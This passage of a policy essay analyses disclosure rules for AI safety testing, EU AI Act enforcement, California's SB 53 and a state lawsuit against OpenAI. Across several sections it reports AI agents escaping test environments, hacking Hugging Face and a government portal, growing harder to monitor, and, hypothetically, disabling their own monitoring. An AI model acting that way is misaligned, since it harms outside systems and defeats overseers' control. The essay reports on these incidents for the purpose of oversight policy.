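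This would make disclosure laws largely unnecessary, but only under several conditions. Customers must know that each company has a result and notice when one is missing. Publishing must be cheap, and companies must be unable to lie about their scores without getting caught. Customers must also care about the results. Grossman was writing about product quality, which affects the buyer. A firm that buys an AI model to write software has little reason to pay more for one that is worse at designing pathogens, because the firm wouldn't bear most of the harm. The market may therefore force companies to reveal how often a model makes coding errors but not how much it would help a terrorist.

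Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can hide bad news when readers don't know whether it has anything to reveal. Suppose 100 developers have one model each, and 30 of the models are dangerous. If everyone knows that all 100 developers ran an accurate test, the 70 with good results publish them and readers can tell that the other 30 models are dangerous. Now suppose only half ran the test and readers don't know which half. Of those 50 developers, 35 get good results and publish them, while 15 get bad results and stay silent, as do the 50 that never tested. Only 15 of the 65 silent developers (23%) are hiding something. Another 15 have dangerous models they never tested, so 30 of the 65 models (46%) are dangerous. Silence is still a bad sign, because the average for all models is 30%, but a reader who treated it as proof of danger would be wrong more often than right.

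Readers of system cards often can't tell whether a company didn't run a test or ran it and didn't report it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, for example, has no tracked category for manipulation. Requiring each company to publish a list of every dangerous-capability test it ran, even without the scores, would take little effort and would help readers know which omissions to worry about. The list would reveal little to an attacker or a competitor.

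### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A company can avoid disclosing awkward results by not running the tests. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in 1985. Without a disclosure law, a seller has trouble proving that it never tested its product. Buyers suspect a seller that publishes nothing of hiding a bad result, so it may as well test and publish. If a law requires sellers to publish every result they have, a seller's claim to have none becomes believable. The seller can then skip testing without arousing the same suspicion, so a duty to disclose may leave the public with less information.

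A simple example shows how a duty to publish can lead a company to skip a test. Suppose the test costs 4 to run, is worth 10 to the company because it catches faults that would be expensive later, and has a 30% chance of a bad result. If the company has to publish a bad result, it loses 30 in sales and lawsuits, an expected cost of 0.3 × 30 = 9. Testing then costs 4 + 9 = 13 in total, which is more than 10, so the company skips the test. If it only has to report a bad result to a regulator in confidence, at a cost of 10, the expected cost of reporting is 3. The total falls to 7, and the company tests. The company breaks even when disclosing a bad result costs it 20, because 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.

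A duty to test keeps a company from choosing to stay ignorant, provided that skipping the test costs more than running it. Testing and publishing would leave this company 3 worse off than doing neither, so the expected penalty for skipping must be above 3. A fine of 10 with a one in four chance of detection is an expected penalty of only 2.5. If the units are millions of dollars, the most that California can seek per violation, $1 million, would be too small even if the state caught every offender.

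If the duty is vague, the company can also run a worse test. Suppose a weak test costs 1 and finds a real problem only a third as often as the proper test. It is worth about 3.3 to the company, and the chance of a bad result drops to 10%. With compulsory publication, the weak test leaves the company 3.3 − 1 − 3 = −0.7, compared with −3 for the proper test, so the company picks the weak one. With confidential reporting, the weak test yields 3.3 − 1 − 1 = 1.3, compared with 3 for the proper test, so the company has no reason to pick the weak one. This is a strong argument for pairing any duty to publish with minimum standards for the tests, as Arnold and Llerena recommend.

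Confidentiality has a drawback too, because fewer people can act on the result. Suppose that publishing a bad result would spare other people 50 units of harm, since rivals would fix the same flaw and hospitals would strengthen their defences. Reporting it confidentially to the regulator would spare them 20, because the regulator would reach only some of them.

| Rule | What the company does | Company's gain | Expected gain to others | Total |
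|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish bad results; no duty to test | No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report bad results in confidence; no duty to test | Proper test | 3 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 9 |
| Publish bad results; duty to run a proper test | Proper test | −3 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 12 |
| Publish bad results; vague duty to test | Weak test | −0.7 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 4.3 |

With these numbers, publication is best if the government can enforce proper testing and worse than confidentiality if it can't. Different numbers could change the ranking. For example, if the regulator warned nobody, the total under confidentiality would drop from 9 to 3, and even publishing the results of weak tests would do better.

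Publication also gives a company a stronger reason to build a safer model. Suppose it could spend 2 to reduce the chance of a bad result from 30% to 20%, and a bad result would cost it 30 if published or 10 if kept confidential. With publication, the improvement would save it an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3, so it would be worth making. With confidentiality, it would save only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the company wouldn't make the improvement unless the regulator insisted. Part of the company's loss from publication is therefore the pressure that disclosure is meant to create.

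One compromise is to let the company report in confidence first and publish once it has fixed the problem. Publication might then cost it 15 instead of 30. The total cost of testing would be 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, still below 10, so the company would test without being forced to, and the public would eventually learn the result.

Real developers have reasons to test that the example leaves out, including their employees' concern about the dangers and their customers' demands. They also publish many unflattering results. In the EU, the Code requires signatories to test, so weak tests are a greater worry there than skipped ones. California's rule on internal use largely lets developers decide how much to assess, which is closer to the situation Matthews and Postlewaite described, but because the summaries are confidential, developers have less reason to avoid testing.

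### Matching the audience to the finding

Legislators don't have to choose one audience for everything. Four arrangements are possible, and each suits some findings better than others.

| Who sees the finding | Main advantage | Main drawback | Findings it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | Fewest leaks; companies have less reason to avoid testing | Depends on one office's skill and honesty | Steps towards a biological weapon; unfixed flaws; plans for future models |
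| Regulator and vetted experts | More skill, and a check on the regulator | Someone has to choose the experts | Weaknesses in safeguards and monitoring; transcripts; full safety cases |
| Public summary, full confidential report | The public learns the conclusion, and someone can check it | A summary can mislead | Dangerous-capability results; extent of internal use; most incidents |
| Full publication | Anyone can find errors | Nobody can take it back | Frameworks; lists of tests; scoring rules; aggregate data on slow social harms |

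The case for showing a finding only to regulators is strongest when the finding is dangerous in itself and few people could do anything useful with it, as with the details of how a model helped to design a pathogen. The case soon weakens for a flaw that thousands of companies need to fix, because secrecy protects them only until an attacker finds the flaw.

Vetted experts are most useful for examining safeguards. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the design of those systems might have led people to find more vulnerabilities, but some of them would not have reported what they found. Experts can also compare companies without revealing one company's information to another. For its published assessment of the risks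 from internal use, METR got access to the strongest internal models at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Vetting outsiders removes much of what makes them valuable. Bommasani and colleagues list the strengths of outside evaluators as their number, variety and independence. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, and they notice things that a small group of similar people would miss. A list of approved experts might have 30 names, and a company or government that chooses them may leave out its critics and opponents. A mixed panel with published criteria and fixed terms would reduce that risk.

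Limiting the findings to a small circle of readers would lose the kind of public discussion that followed the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena observe that most of the people who analysed the breach worked outside government, and that employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked many of the best questions. These included how hard it had been to escape from the test environment and what instructions the agents had received. A reasonably detailed public account was enough for them to see that these questions mattered, without access to secret material.

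For most findings, a public summary backed by a full confidential report seems the best starting point. The summary gives people enough to ask questions, and the full report lets those with access check the answers. Charnock and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about internal models, but they would let companies decide what goes in each version until the risks of disclosure are clearer. This gives the most discretion to the party with the strongest motive to withhold information. A better rule would set minimum contents for the summary, such as the list of tests, the main scores with and without safeguards, and any disagreement with outside evaluators. A company that wanted to withhold one of these would have to persuade the regulator first.

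Some findings need no confidential version once the developer has removed personal details. Data suggesting that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, or that a model marks down older job applicants, is of little use to an attacker but could be very useful to psychologists, employers and users. The main reason left to keep it secret is to avoid embarrassment. The same applies to choices of method, such as counting a refusal as a success, which greatly affect the result but reveal nothing dangerous.

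A single test can produce findings for every tier. In the earlier example, a model attacked a simulated hospital network and once escaped to probe a real company's server. The public could see the score and learn of the escape. Vetted experts could read the transcripts to judge whether the simulation was realistic. Hospitals and software suppliers would need the technical details of any flaw in their systems, even if nobody else should have them yet, and the company whose server the model probed would need to know immediately. The regulator would get all of this, plus the developer's plans for its next model. Once the suppliers had fixed the flaws, the developer could add most of the technical details to the public version, with a deadline set in advance so that it couldn't delay indefinitely.

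## What regulators can demand, and what they have done

A regulator that receives a full report may still need to ask for missing evidence, run its own tests on the model or stop the model's sale. The European Commission has been able to do all three for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In California, Cal OES collects the confidential reports and the Attorney General can sue developers. By early December, neither the Commission nor California appeared to have fined a frontier developer for mismanaging a systemic or catastrophic risk. But California had sued OpenAI, and the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

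### The Commission's powers

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to a legal article on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A signatory of the Code should already have sent a Model Report, so these requests are most useful for obtaining what the report left out, such as a test that the developer considered irrelevant.

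If the answers aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts to help, and it can ask the company for access to the model, including its source code. Britain's AISI depends on the company's agreement for such access.

Article 93 lets the Commission require corrective measures, restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so an office that can't test models well would struggle to use this power. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the company, and it can make any safeguards the company offers legally binding.

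Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same in each case, so refusing to cooperate in order to hide a breach could cost a company as much as the breach itself.

Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the office. In the earlier hospital example, the maker of the appointment software could report that the developer had left out information it was required to give its customers. A well-supported complaint could give the office grounds for a request.

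### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August, but Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the requests had gone out that week.

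One set of questions covered safety and security. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Answers to the last question could fill a gap in the public record, because the Belfer Center found no documented response to most of the significant findings it studied. A second set of questions, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data.

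Virkkunen did not name any recipients at first. She said some providers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so a company's absence from the list would not mean that officials were satisfied with it. In October she confirmed that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a German news agency report. She did not name the Chinese companies, and it is unclear whether they were asked about safety, copyright or both.

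Sources also disagree about whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company can decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems but cannot give a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, it describes requests as binding and warns of fines for ignoring them. The German report also calls the requests binding. Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer but that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for silence, which fits most of this evidence. A company that ignored the first letter would therefore gain some time but draw closer attention from the AI Office.

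The Commission followed up in October with questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU;
- how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
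- what it knew about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The question about monitoring applies to a model still on sale as well as to past incidents. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra despite acknowledging that its reasoning was harder to monitor, so the answer could affect whether officials accept the company's case for the model.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The sources thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that the AI Act's research exemption didn't cover the incidents.

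If proceedings open in January, they will start about six months after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since the attack. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the Commission had no enforcement powers in July and needs evidence that would survive a court challenge. But a regulator that takes six months to open a case will often be investigating a model the company has already replaced.

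An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, urges the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Verification is probably the more urgent demand, because further requests would produce more statements from the companies, and the AI Office would still need a way to tell which were true.

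### California's first year

Cal OES receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, demand further documents or fine a company. If a summary contains one reassuring sentence, Cal OES can ask for the evidence, but the developer can refuse.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens can't sue a developer for failing to comply. No penalties and no count of the reports Cal OES has received appear to have become public in the act's first eleven months. Cal OES doesn't have to publish its first anonymised annual report until 2027. It is therefore too early to say whether developers have been reporting properly.

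*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. The act is meant to produce better evidence for later laws. It leaves companies to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence for them, and relies on public bodies to verify their claims.

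When Governor Newsom signed the act in 2025, the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that it would make companies prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that some of those risks have since occurred, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. This weakens the complaint, although the harm so far has been much smaller than the catastrophes the act defines.

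The study identifies several early decisions that will shape how the act works, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It recommends that California:

- strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and assess companies' claims;
- make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents;
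- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI.

These recommendations address real weaknesses, because Cal OES has few means of verifying what developers publish. Reports will also become harder to sort if legislators widen the definition of an incident, since a few urgent warnings could arrive among hundreds of minor ones.

Since the study, one of its writers has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how much regulators and developers draw on the same small group of experts, but they don't discredit the recommendations.

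### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the state's first major case against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing. He had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and subpoenaed the company for evidence soon afterwards. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models.

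The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

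Bonta brought his two claims under older laws rather than SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, one relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Using the older laws spares the state from proving that the breach met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It also lets the state ask the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from misconduct.

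The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. An order to improve monitoring would probably do more for safety than a penalty near the lower figure.

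State lawyers write in the complaint that, by OpenAI's own account to them, its agents got out of its control on more than 80 occasions during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to a June episode in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

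The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both could be right, since a company can give many briefings without handing over the internal records behind them.

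The lawsuit might produce those records. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, quotes Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who expects that discovery, in which each side must give the other evidence, could yield a "fuller accounting" of what happened. Myrow warns that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial. She also reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face, and that the Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide investigation could take years.

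California may soon give its officials stronger powers. In a September executive order, Newsom asked for proposals to count loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" as critical safety incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). That suggests his office doubted whether the present definition covers them. The same article reports that the November recommendations would widen incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, and let it limit recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order a model's immediate shutdown.

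A shutdown power could matter most for unreleased models. The Commission can take a model off the market under Article 93, but that achieves nothing if the model was never on sale and is causing harm from inside the company. The recommendations still need legislation. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom had considered calling a special legislative session, and that he vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement two years earlier.

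### Whether regulators have enough staff

The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many work there now. In a hypothetical year when ten developers each send three Model Reports, and four specialists spend three weeks examining each one, the work would take 30 × 4 × 3 = 360 person-weeks, or about eight people working 45 weeks a year.

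Retesting the models would take far more people. If five specialists spent eight weeks on each of 30 models, the unit would need another 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 people. It would also need staff for incidents, requests for information and court cases. A unit of 100 could probably manage all of this. A unit of 20 could read every report but would have to choose which models to test, and companies might guess which ones it would skip.

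The Commission can also draw on the scientific panel and its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, who supports model testing and evaluation. Outside experts can spot a weak argument in a report, but most presumably have other jobs, so they can't replace permanent staff who follow one developer's models over several years.

Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study. Its AI team probably doesn't need to be as large as the Commission's, because Cal OES has fewer powers, but it still needs someone who can recognise a worrying sentence in a short summary. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to rely on outside auditors for some of this work, particularly detailed investigations after an incident.

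### What employees can report

Regulators can ask better questions if an employee tells them about a test or an incident that the company did not disclose. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for such reports. EU whistleblowing law protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, but it may offer little practical help to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fires her for using the channel.

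The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 is narrower than the bill's early supporters wanted. Legislators removed contractors from it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. The law covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act.

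An engineer who only maintained the internal system that OpenAI's agents took over in July might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, which for a large developer now includes breaking its published safety framework. Her position would be weaker if she had seen something alarming that no law or framework forbade. Employees are most likely to see such things when a technology is new, so the narrow definition could deprive regulators of some of their earliest warnings.

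### Where a confidential finding can go

SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports and certain reports from employees to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The clause that allows this doesn't mention developers' quarterly summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. If a developer reported in a summary that an unreleased model had learned to switch off the software that monitors it, the clause would not authorize Cal OES to pass that warning to others who could act on it.

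If the developer had filed the same facts as a critical safety incident, Cal OES could have sent them to the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. Cal OES's power to share the warning therefore depends partly on which form the company fills in. This is hard to justify, because a model that can disable its monitoring may matter just as much to national security before it causes an incident.

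Suppose the AI Office learns from a Model Report that a released model can exploit a flaw in widely used hospital software. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The AI Office could alert national authorities in the EU, and hospitals could receive a warning that described the flaw without revealing how the developer built or tested the model. The AI Office could also share the confidential details with a foreign regulator under an agreement that guaranteed adequate confidentiality.

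| Possible recipient | Internal-use summary held by Cal OES | Incident report held by Cal OES | Finding held by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other officials in the same jurisdiction | Only those with a specific need to know | Governor, legislature and appropriate state agencies | National authorities in the EU |
| US federal government | No clear route | Yes | Confidential details under an agreement |
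| Regulators in other countries | No clear route | No clear route | Confidential details under an agreement |
| Hospitals and rival developers | No clear route | No clear route | A warning without protected details |
| The public | No | Anonymised information in the annual report | A warning without protected details |

These confidentiality rules bind officials but not the developer, so Cal OES could ask the company to tell the federal government about the model directly, or to file an incident report that the office could forward. A cooperative company might agree within hours. If the company refused, Cal OES would know about the danger but would have no clear authority under SB 53 to pass the summary on.

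Legislators could fix this by extending the rule for incident reports to the summaries, at least when officials see a serious risk. They could also let Cal OES send affected companies a warning with trade secrets removed. Leaks would become somewhat more likely, because more people would handle sensitive information. But the office could share a single finding with a named agency without sharing the whole archive, and the added risk seems acceptable if it gets a warning to people who can use it.
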